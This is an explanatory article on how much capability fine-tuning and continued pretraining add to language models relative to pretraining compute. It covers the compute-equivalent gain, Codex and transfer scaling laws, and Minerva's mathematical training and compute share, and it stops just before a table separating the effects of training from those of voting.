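# How much capability small and domain-specific fine-tuning adds to language models, and at what share of training compute

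## Further training, its compute cost and the compute-equivalent gain

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already been trained. The first training of a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning it on mathematics papers, program code, medical questions or a few hundred worked examples takes a small fraction of that compute. On tests of the chosen subject, the result sometimes matches a model trained with many times more compute. It is less clear what the extra training did in such cases. It may have taught the model something new, brought out an ability that the model already had but seldom showed, or mostly accustomed the model to the form of the test. The question matters outside the laboratories too, because far more organisations can afford to fine-tune a leading model than to train one from scratch.

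### Pretraining and what comes after it

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones and average roughly three-quarters of a word in English. The model is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model a very large body of general text, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens this way. The model learns some grammar and arithmetic without being given the rules, because both help it predict text.

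The base model is the model before the extra training under discussion. Often it comes straight from pretraining, but people also fine-tune models that have already been through several later stages of training, and a gain over such a model is harder to interpret. The term "fine-tuning" covers at least three practices.

Continued pretraining trains the model on the same task as before, predicting the next token, but uses raw text from one field, such as research papers or source code from public repositories. This text usually amounts to billions of tokens and is meant to give the model more of the field's knowledge and notation. If the text is too narrow, the model can lose earlier abilities, which is known as forgetting.

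Supervised fine-tuning needs far less data than pretraining. Each item pairs a prompt with a good answer, and a dataset may hold from a few hundred to several million pairs. The model is usually trained to predict only the answer's tokens, so it learns to respond to a request instead of continuing any given text. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

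Mid-training falls between pretraining and these last steps, both in time and in size. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 and still has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes a typical mixture of specialised material such as code and mathematics, some text in the form of instructions, and more general pretraining text to guard against forgetting. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the stage as strengthening chosen skills (mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents) while preserving the model's basic competence.

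Mid-training differs little from continued pretraining, and training on the same fifty billion tokens of mathematics could count as either. It is continued pretraining when an outside group uses the tokens to specialise a finished model, and mid-training when a developer schedules them as a late stage of training its own general model.

### What the extra training costs

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For a language model a simple rule gives a good estimate:

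training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The rule leaves out some smaller terms. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, only the active parameters count. Beam, a model of this type, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion of them for any one token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

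For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model leaves the number of parameters as it was. When one divides the compute of the extra training by the compute of pretraining, the six and the parameters therefore cancel, and what remains is a ratio of tokens:

compute share = extra tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

InstructGPT is the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in 2022. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates its fine-tuning compute from published details. The supervised fine-tuning made 16 passes over about 13,000 human-written demonstrations of how to carry out an instruction. If every demonstration filled 2,048 tokens, the most that GPT-3 could read at once, the model saw 13,000 × 16 × 2,048 tokens, or about 426 million.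 GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so the compute share was 0.14%. Most demonstrations were presumably shorter, so the true share was probably lower.

Fine-tuning's share of compute depends as much on the pretraining as on the fine-tuning. Under the compute-optimal recipe of 2022, a model with 8 billion parameters would be pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens, and a fine-tuning run of 1 billion tokens would have a share of 0.6%. Developers now pretrain far past that point, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same fine-tuning run has a share of 0.006%.

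The share of training compute also excludes human work and, where a stronger model wrote the training answers, the compute that model used. For example, a 2023 project trained a model to check mathematical solutions step by step. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning used about 0.001% as much compute as pretraining, but people also labelled 800,000 reasoning steps by hand, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds a step.

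### What it buys: the compute-equivalent gain

A cost of 0.14% means little without some measure of what it bought, and raw test scores are a poor one. Ten more points may be a large advance on one test and a trivial one on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into the pretraining compute that would have produced it. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

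1. Measure the score of a model with pretraining compute C and no fine-tuning.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the fine-tuning.
3. Estimate C′, the pretraining compute at which a model without the fine-tuning would reach the score from step 2.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that fine-tuning raised the score on this test as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have. The same method works for improvements that involve no training, such as better prompts, and most of the published estimates exceed 5. Ideally, the untuned models are compute-optimal, meaning that their balance of parameters and training tokens gives the best score for their compute. A large model trained on too few tokens scores lower than it could have with the same compute, so comparing a small tuned model with it overstates the gain.

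Step 3 is the hard one because nobody trains a new large model just to find the point at which it would match a small fine-tuned one. Here is an invented example of what people do instead. A laboratory has pretrained three models of one family and fine-tuned only the smallest. It gives them all the same mathematics test.

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Score without fine-tuning | Score with fine-tuning |
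|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10²² | 20% | 35% |
| Medium | 10²³ | 30% | – |
| Large | 10²⁴ | 40% | – |

The tuned small model beats the untuned medium model, which had ten times its compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is more than 10. This lower bound needs no assumption about the shape of the curve between the models, but it is coarse because it depends on which larger models exist. Without the medium model, the table would give no useful bound, since the tuned small model's 35% is below the large model's 40%.

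A point estimate requires a fitted line. In the table every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so the untuned scores lie on a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

score = 20 + 10 × log₁₀(C ÷ 10²²)

Setting the score to 35 makes the logarithm 1.5, so the gain is 10 to the power 1.5, or about 32, which is well above the lower bound. Davidson and colleagues ask for untuned models at three or more scales before fitting such a line. They also warn that real scores often depart from a line, for example by staying flat over a long stretch or even falling as models grow. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the score, because the score ends up in an exponent. If the tuned model had scored 38% instead of 35%, the gain would have been 63, and on a test with a few hundred questions, a three-point difference can easily be due to chance.

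A compute-equivalent gain applies to one test at one scale. Fine-tuning on algebra might raise an algebra score as much as thirty times the pretraining compute would and leave a history score unchanged, whereas the extra pretraining would very likely have raised both. Scale matters because the large model in the table might benefit more from the same data than the small one did, or less. If the benefit differs, the factor by which an untuned model's compute must grow to match a tuned model differs from the factor by which tuning reduces the compute needed to match an untuned model.

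The compute-equivalent gain also loses its meaning where more pretraining barely changes the score. Suppose the three untuned models score 20%, 21% and 22% on a second test, and fine-tuning lifts the small one to 25%. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute now adds only one point, so the five-point improvement corresponds to a factor of 100,000. The factor is that large mostly because pretraining barely improves scores on this test.

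Davidson and colleagues ran into the same problem, with the sign reversed, when they estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step before it answers. On a set of algebra problems called Aqua, they had untuned scores for models of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the larger model did worse. The line therefore sloped downwards, and the calculation gave a gain of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the compute, even though the prompting raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

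### The tests, and how far models have outgrown them

Five tests recur throughout the literature on fine-tuning since 2021:

- HumanEval supplies the description of a short program, and automatic checks run the code that the model writes.
- GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems at grade-school level.
- MATH takes its problems from high-school mathematics competitions. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of them.
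- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a real contest for strong school students with 30 new problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so, as *SOD* (2026) notes, a program can grade it by exact match.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so careful evaluators repeat the test and average the results. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) averages over 8 attempts at each mathematics problem, and *Riemann-Bench* (2026) over 100. The more lenient pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds.

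Majority voting also uses many attempts, but the model submits only the most common answer. If fifty attempts end in 5 and twenty end in 4, it submits 5. Voting raises scores without any training, but it uses many times the computation per question. Comparing a tuned model that votes with an untuned model that gets a single attempt therefore overstates the gain from fine-tuning, because some of the difference comes from voting.

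Repeated attempts do not remove the sampling error that comes from a small test. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and for a model that solves about half of them, chance in which problems appeared that year can contribute a standard error of up to 9 points.

All five tests are now too easy to distinguish between the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and statistical noise could account for the differences between them. They examined 60 tests and found high or very high saturation in 29. On MATH-500, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, compared with 6.9% for the best model in the 2021 paper that introduced MATH. They also call HumanEval saturated. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark, and frontier models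 now routinely exceed 90% on MMLU, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). AIME was the last of the five to saturate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists scores of 97.1% to 99.2% on the 2026 contest for three recent models.

A near-perfect score on MATH-500 no longer distinguishes a leading model. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the Indian model Sarvam-105B has a reported MATH-500 score of 98.6% but trails the frontier by roughly 15 points on a test of graduate-level science. The frontier developers in that survey no longer report MATH-500 or MMLU scores.

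Scores from before 2025 on these tests therefore no longer show what the best models can do. They remain useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version, provided both score well below the ceiling. Near the ceiling, more compute barely raises the score, so the compute-equivalent gain is not a usable measure, just as it isn't on a test where pretraining doesn't improve scores.

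## Codex and the scaling law for transfer (2021)

The compute-equivalent gain measures the value of fine-tuning by the pretraining compute it replaces. In 2021, two years before that measure appeared, researchers at OpenAI measured the value of pretraining by the fine-tuning data it replaces. OpenAI also presented Codex that year, a set of GPT models that were further trained at length on Python code. Starting from GPT-3 improved Codex less than its developers had expected, and the work on data helps explain why.

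### Pretraining measured in data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models of many sizes to predict Python. Some started from random parameters and trained only on Python. Others first pretrained on 24 billion characters of web pages, Wikipedia and books. A third group pretrained on an equal mix of such text and code in other programming languages. The team trained every model until it stopped improving, then measured its loss on unseen Python. Loss measures prediction error, and it falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next token.

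When Python data was scarce, larger models trained from scratch did no better than smaller ones, because they were all limited by the amount of data. The pretrained models kept improving with size. To measure this advantage, the team calculated how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to match each fine-tuned model's loss when trained from scratch. The effective data transferred is that amount minus the Python used in fine-tuning. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining was equivalent to about 1,000 times that much additional Python.

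Where data is scarce, a simple power law describes the results:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the fine-tuning data, both measured in characters of Python. N is the number of parameters, excluding vocabulary and position embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k is 1.9 × 10⁴, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Making the model ten times larger therefore multiplies D_T by 2.4, and fine-tuning on a hundred times more Python multiplies it by 2.3.

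Dividing the total effective data by the data actually used gives the effective data multiplier:

multiplier = (D_F + D_T) ÷ D_F

The multiplier shrinks as the fine-tuning dataset grows, because D_T rises only with the 0.18th power of D_F.

Pretraining on the mix of text and other code left β unchanged, raised k to 2.1 × 10⁵ and lowered α to 0.096. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a lower α as a sign that the two kinds of data are more similar. With no Python fine-tuning, including other programming languages made pretraining worth roughly ten times as much Python data, a smaller gain than the team had expected.

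### One million characters and 159 billion

The largest Codex model has 12 billion parameters, and raising that number to the power 0.38 gives about 6,760. Suppose someone fine-tunes a text-pretrained model of this size on one million characters of Python, roughly the length of a long novel. One million to the power 0.18 is about 12, so the law gives

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 12 × 6,760 ≈ 1.5 billion characters

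and pretraining multiplies the data about 1,500 times.

Codex had 159 gigabytes of Python, or 159 billion characters at one character per byte. The same calculation gives a D_T of about 13 billion. This is more transferred data than in the first case, but it is small next to 159 billion characters, so the multiplier is only 1.08. In the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, 31 gigabytes held 22 billion characters. At that ratio, the multiplier for Codex would be 1.11.

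Both cases extrapolate the fit, since 12 billion parameters is several times the size of the largest model used for it, and the Codex dataset is several times larger than the team's. The law also covers only the low-data regime, which the team defines as less than a tenth of the data that would bring a model within about 1% of its best possible loss. The fit broke down beyond that limit, and it is approximate even within it. For the 40-million-parameter model, the formula gives a factor of about 470, half of what the team read off its curves. The two multipliers are reliable as a contrast between a very large benefit and almost none, but not as exact figures.

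The multipliers also apply to data, not compute. In the first case, pretraining removes the need to collect 1.5 billion characters of Python, but training on those characters would have taken little compute. Even if every character were a separate token and the model went through them ten times, it would process 15 billion tokens, 5% of the 300 billion used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining takes far more compute in total, but it is worthwhile because the Python may not exist, or because someone else has already done the pretraining.

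Pretraining can raise a model's final loss when fine-tuning data is plentiful. In the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues, models with one million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python reached a lower loss when trained from scratch. The small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. The team called this ossification, on the idea that pretraining leaves a small model's parameters in a state that is hard to change. The effect may partly reflect the training settings, which the team carried over from natural-language training and barely adjusted for fine-tuning. The team left open whether large models would behave differently.

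### How OpenAI built Codex

OpenAI's staff had noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description, although nobody had trained it to do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe training such models on much more code. In May 2020 they collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. This gave 179 gigabytes of unique files under one megabyte each. They removed files that a program had probably generated, files with very long lines and files with few letters or digits, which left 159 gigabytes.

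They also added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths to GPT-3's vocabulary, which was suited to ordinary prose. Python files contain many spaces because indentation marks a program's structure, so the new tokens let the model represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

The training then ran for 100 billion tokens. OpenAI had pretrained each of the eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced them. Codex's training therefore used about a third as much compute as pretraining. For the 12-billion-parameter model, that was about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP on top of 2 × 10²² for pretraining. The share for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning was 0.14%, more than 200 times smaller. Measured by compute, Codex was large-scale continued pretraining, though it is often cited as an early success of fine-tuning.

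On HumanEval, which the same team wrote for the purpose, the GPT models solved almost nothing at any size. Codex improved steadily with size:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, up to 12 billion parameters | near 0% | near 0% |
| Codex, 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |

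GPT-J was a freely available general model whose pretraining data included 8% code from GitHub. Codex-300M roughly matched it with a twentieth of the parameters. With one attempt per problem, Codex-300M solved 13.2% of HumanEval and GPT-J solved 11.6%. That is a difference of only two or three of the 164 problems, so the two are best treated as equal on this measure. These scores are only of historical interest now that HumanEval is saturated.

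The pass@100 column helps show whether the code training added an ability or brought out an existing one. A model that can program but seldom does should sometimes succeed when given a hundred attempts, but GPT models of comparable size still solved almost no problems. Because the GPT scores stay near zero at every size, we need to compare Codex with other models to express its improvement in terms of compute.

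The new ability was narrow. On APPS, where most problems require whole programs instead of single functions, Codex-12B solved about 4% of the introductory problems on a single attempt and almost none at competition level. OpenAI also built artificial tasks by chaining simple steps, such as converting a string to lower case and then deleting every third character. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three.

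### Why starting from GPT-3 hardly mattered

Chen and colleagues expected GPT-3 to be a good starting point because HumanEval describes its problems in English, which GPT-3 already handled well. But models that started from GPT-3 ended up no better than models trained on the code from scratch. The team suggested that the dataset might have been too large for pretraining to matter. The models that started from GPT-3 did converge faster, so the team started from GPT-3 in all later experiments.

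The transfer law quantifies this explanation. With a multiplier of 1.08, starting from GPT-3 is equivalent to training on 8% more Python. Loss falls slowly as data increases. If it is inversely proportional to the 0.1 power of the amount of data, for instance, 8% more data lowers it by less than 1%, which a test of 164 problems could not detect. The faster convergence is also consistent with what Hernandez and colleagues found on a large Python dataset. Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch reached about the same best loss for a given amount of compute, but fine-tuned models stayed close to it for much more of their training. So Codex's skill came overwhelmingly from the Python it was trained on, and starting from GPT-3 mainly shortened the training.

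Reusing an earlier model still saves compute in this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which developers copied 5.69 billion parameters from their previous model into a new one. The new model needed 12.6 billion tokens to reach a given training loss, compared with 21.5 billion when training started from random parameters. The trial covers only early training, so it does not show whether the advantage lasts.

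A later experiment at Meta fits the law less well. Meta built the Code Llama family of programming models by training its general Llama 2 models on 500 billion more tokens (a trillion for the largest), 85% of them code. It had originally trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so for most sizes the extra training took 25% as much compute as the original training. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) also trained an identical 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same mixture. After all 500 billion tokens, it had only reached the loss that the model based on Llama 2 had reached 240 billion tokens earlier, and the gap was still growing. If starting from Llama 2 had given only a head start, the gap would have closed.

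The two results don't quite conflict, because the transfer law compares models that have stopped improving, and Code Llama was still getting better when its training ended. Llama 2 was also pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, including 80 billion tokens of code, while Hernandez and colleagues used 24 billion characters, or roughly 6 billion tokens, for pretraining. Their formula has no term for the amount of pretraining, so it doesn't account for this difference.

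### Codex-S: training on problems like the test

HumanEval problems each require one self-contained function, while most Python on GitHub is in other forms, such as configuration files, scripts and large classes. OpenAI therefore followed the code training with supervised fine-tuning on problems like HumanEval's and called the resulting model Codex-S.

About 10,000 of the problems came from programming contests and interview-practice sites, which supplied statements and solutions. These sites usually hide their tests, so the team built its own from the examples in each problem or recovered test cases by submitting wrong answers. Another 40,000 or so came from open-source projects that test their code automatically. The team ran those tests, recorded each function's inputs and outputs, and turned these into new tests. The contest problems resemble puzzles, while most of the recorded functions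 are building blocks of everyday tools.

To check the problems, the team had Codex-12B attempt each one 100 times and discarded those it never solved as ambiguous or too hard. They repeated the check several times to remove functions whose results changed from run to run. At most about 50,000 problems could have remained, a tiny set compared with 159 gigabytes of code. The model trained only on the solutions, for fewer than 10 billion tokens, so this stage used less than 3.3% of the pretraining compute.

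Chen and colleagues report that the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 28.8% to 37.7% on HumanEval. Across sizes, the average improvement was 6.5 points on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100. The larger rise on pass@100 means that more problems came within reach, but it may not reflect new ability, because pass@100 can rise a lot when rare solutions become somewhat more common. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a batch of 100 has a 39% chance of containing a correct answer. At one success in 50 attempts, the chance is 87%.

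The team kept only problems that Codex could already solve at least occasionally and put them in HumanEval's format, so I think most of the gain from this stage came from elicitation and familiarity with the task. The human-written solutions may also have taught the model something, and the published results can't separate these effects.

### Later transfer laws

Hernandez and colleagues studied one target, Python, and left the amount of pretraining out of their law. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a different form, which earlier research on images had proposed:

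loss = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponents α and β are unrelated to those in the 2021 law. As pretraining grows without limit, the term with p vanishes but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, remains. Only fine-tuning data can reduce the loss due to G.

He took 15 checkpoints, or saved stages, from the pretraining of an open model with 2.8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on small samples from five datasets. The fitted gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 0.60 for company emails, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people. The ordering makes sense at the extremes, because the pretraining data included plenty of mathematical writing but could not teach the model the biographies of invented people. With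 unlimited pretraining and 1,000 tokens of fine-tuning data, the formula still gives a removable loss of about 0.11 for the mathematics papers and 1.10 for the encyclopedia. A fixed budget is therefore better spent mostly on pretraining for the mathematics papers and mostly on collecting data for the encyclopedia.

The gap can be small even when two kinds of data are dissimilar. The fifth dataset, the genome of a house cat, had a gap of only 0.55. Barnett attributes this to how little a model can learn from a genome, which leaves little for fine-tuning to add. Another limitation is that the pretraining data included the emails. The samples were also at most 1,100 tokens, or about 800 words, so these results don't test the law at the scale of Codex.

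Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested such formulas on much larger amounts of data. In more than 450 runs, with base models of up to a billion parameters, they varied both the general pretraining and the later training. For some models, the later training was continued pretraining on code or mathematics. Longer general pretraining gave this later training a better start but made each further token of code or mathematics less useful. The exponent on the fine-tuning data therefore falls with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens in Liew and Kato's formula, while the transfer-gap law keeps it constant. On runs left out of the fit, the prediction error of the transfer-gap form was 1.4 times as large as that of their formula for code and 1.9 times as large for mathematics.

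Their result resembles a gradual form of ossification. Taken literally, their formula also implies that with enough second-stage data, a less pretrained model eventually overtakes a more pretrained one. They looked for this crossover in models they had enlarged between the two stages, but random variation between runs was too large for them to find clear evidence of it.

A crossover did appear in experiments with human languages. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models that started from a multilingual checkpoint. The models that started from the checkpoint were better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Similarly, in *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that mixing natural language into the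 training data of code models helps when compute is limited and hurts when it is plentiful. Both results agree with the 2021 finding that other data substitutes for target data mainly while target data is scarce.

Long pretraining can also make a model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was 2% to 3% worse on several tests than the one with 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. The same changes to the parameters destroyed more of what the longer-trained model had learned. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens, so the evidence so far concerns small models with extremely long pretraining. The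 cause also differs from that of ossification, in which the small models of 2021 fell behind when they had a great deal of fine-tuning data.

The constants in any of these laws depend on how the training is done. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) applied the idea of effective data to 150-million-parameter models with 4 million tokens of target data. For code, mixing general text back into the fine-tuning had the same effect as using 1.09 times as much target data. Putting the code at the end of one continuous training run, instead of in a separate fine-tuning stage, had the same effect as using 9.9 times as much. The second change left the model's size and the amount of code, the two quantities in the 2021 law, the same. A value such as 1.9 × 10⁴ for k is therefore specific to one training recipe as well as to the pair of English and Python.

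### Code becomes part of general pretraining

GPT-J showed in 2021 that a general model with some code in its pretraining could program a little without a separate code stage. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) gave developers a second reason to include code. It reports that a 2.6-billion-parameter model with code in its pretraining did better than a 13-billion-parameter model without it on a set of reasoning tasks, most of which had nothing to do with programming. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open pretraining dataset of 3 trillion tokens, describes including some code as common practice even for models not intended for programming.

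In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty (2024) varied the share of code in the pretraining data under controlled conditions. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks whose answers have a formal structure, but it could hurt on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compares many existing models and puts the best share of code for natural-language reasoning at 15% to 25%.

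Fine-tuning on code starts from a much higher base when the pretraining data already includes code. Llama 2's pretraining data included 80 billion tokens of code, close to Codex's 100 billion but only 4% of Llama 2's total. Rozière and colleagues report a HumanEval score of 30.5% for the 70-billion-parameter version before any additional code training, slightly above Codex-12B. Additional code training raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.2% to 33.5%, whereas Codex's gain started from zero.

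## Minerva: continued pretraining on mathematics (2022)

In June 2022 Google presented Minerva, a set of three language models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Google built them by further training PaLM, its general language model of that year, on mathematical text (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). PaLM could already solve some mathematics problems, whereas GPT-3 had solved almost no HumanEval problems before the code training, so Minerva shows more clearly what continued pretraining added at each size.

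### Keeping the formulas

Many web pages contain formulas in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, which a script called MathJax converts into readable form when the page loads. Software that prepares ordinary training data keeps the prose but strips out scripts and formatting, and often the formulas with them. A page might then read "the energy is, where m is the mass", or mc² might become mc2. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) write in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the project, that standard cleaning often removes symbols and formatting essential to the meaning. A model can therefore be trained on a great deal of such text that contains few intact formulas.

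Lewkowycz and colleagues prepared their web pages in four steps:

1. They took pages, as of January 2022, whose code contained either of two strings that indicate mathematical content.
2. In about 80% of these pages, they found the formulas in LaTeX or a simpler notation called AsciiMath, inside particular tags, and kept them as text.
3. The other pages mostly held their formulas in MathML, a bulkier format, which the team discarded.
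4. They deleted duplicate encodings of the same formulas and kept only pages in English.

This left 60 gigabytes of text, or 17.5 billion tokens.

The research papers came from the preprint server arXiv, which stores their LaTeX source. The team started with 2 million papers posted up to February 2021. They removed LaTeX comments, everything before the first section heading, and everything from the bibliography or appendix onwards, then put the title and abstract back. They dropped papers that had no section headings, exceeded 75,000 tokens or averaged more than 0.6 tokens per character, far more than normal prose. The remaining 1.2 million papers supplied 21 billion tokens.

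The two mathematical datasets held 38.5 billion tokens in total. Each made up 47.5% of the training mixture, and the last 5% was general text from PaLM's pretraining data, presumably to limit forgetting. PaLM had not been trained on either dataset before, although its general web text may have included some of the same pages without their formulas.

Google also had better raw material than outside groups. In *OpenWebMath*, Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) applied Minerva's extraction rules to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found very few of the tags those rules rely on. They suspect that Google's copies were saved after the pages' scripts had run. Common Crawl saves pages before the scripts run, when the LaTeX is still between dollar signs or other delimiters, which vary by site. Paster and colleagues wrote software to find these delimiters and released 14.7 billion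 tokens of mathematical web text, because Google had published neither Minerva nor its data.

Minerva's scores don't isolate the effect of careful extraction, because Minerva was also trained on far more mathematics than PaLM. A later experiment in *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The researchers re-extracted web pages that earlier open datasets had selected, using a text-only browser that preserves formulas and a language model that rewrites them all in LaTeX. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 billion more tokens, 30% of them mathematics, and changed only the mathematical dataset between runs. The model scored 44.2% on MATH with the new dataset, compared with 34.6% and 31.6% with two older ones. The datasets also differ in size and filtering, so better formulas may not account for the whole difference.

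### The compute share, and a published estimate that is too high

Google had pretrained all three sizes of PaLM on 780 billion tokens, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Dividing Minerva's extra tokens by that number gives the compute share:

| Model | Extra tokens | Passes over the mathematical data | Extra compute (FLOP) | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 164 billion | 4.0 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 21% |
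| Minerva 62B | 109 billion | 2.7 | 4.1 × 10²² | 14% |
| Minerva 540B | 26 billion | 0.6 | 8.4 × 10²² | 3.3% |

Continued pretraining made up the smallest share of training compute for the largest model, but still used about ten times as much compute as it did for the smallest. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the largest model highly undertrained compared with the other two. It was trained on less than two-thirds of the mathematical data, while the 8B model went through all of it about four times.

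Davidson and colleagues estimate from hardware time, instead of tokens, that training the largest Minerva model took about 10% as much compute as pretraining PaLM. Lewkowycz and colleagues report training the model for 29 days on a "v4-1024", a cluster of Google's fourth-generation TPU chips. Davidson and colleagues took this to mean 1,024 chips, which gives about 710,000 chip-hours. PaLM's pretraining took about 7.4 million chip-hours, on 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours.

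However, the number in the cluster's name counts cores. Each chip has two cores, and Google Cloud's *TPU v4* documentation lists a v4-1024 as 512 chips. The extra training therefore took about 356,000 chip-hours, or 4.8% of PaLM's total.

The amount of computation the training required fits a count of cores much better than a count of chips. Each chip can perform at most 275 trillion operations per second. The chips that trained the 8B and 62B models ran at about 40% of that maximum if the names count cores, and at about 20% if they count chips. Google reports 44% to 56% for its own benchmarks on the same hardware and 46% for PaLM.

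The remaining gap between 4.8% and 3.3% comes from chip efficiency. The chips that trained Minerva 540B ran at about 24% of their maximum speed, perhaps because they processed small batches of 32 text sequences, while the chips that pretrained PaLM averaged about 35% over the 1,200 hours. Minerva's chips therefore took longer to do the same amount of arithmetic. For the largest model, 3.3% is the better figure for the share of compute, and the published 10% is about three times too high. For the two smaller models, 10% is too low.

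### What training bought and what voting bought

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the models on MATH, GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU. They also built OCWCourses, a test of 272 problems from Massachusetts Institute of Technology courses on subjects from solid-state chemistry to special relativity. The prompts included a few example questions with answers, and the models had no calculator.

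| Test | Model size | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8B | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| MATH | 62B | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| MATH | 540B | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| OCWCourses | 8B | 1.5% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| OCWCourses | 62B | 5.9% | 12.9% | 23.5% |
| OCWCourses | 540B | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |
| GSM8K | 8B | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| GSM8K | 62B | 33.0% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
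| GSM8K | 540B | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| MMLU-STEM | 8B | 22.0% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| MMLU-STEM | 62B | 39.1% | 53.9% | 63.5% |
| MMLU-STEM | 540B | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

For the voting scores on MATH, the two smaller models made 256 attempts at each problem and the largest made 64. The other tests used between 16 and 100. Google's announcement compared the voting scores of the largest model with earlier records, such as 50.3% against 6.9% on MATH. Those figures combine the effects of training and voting. The next table separates them, in percentage points:

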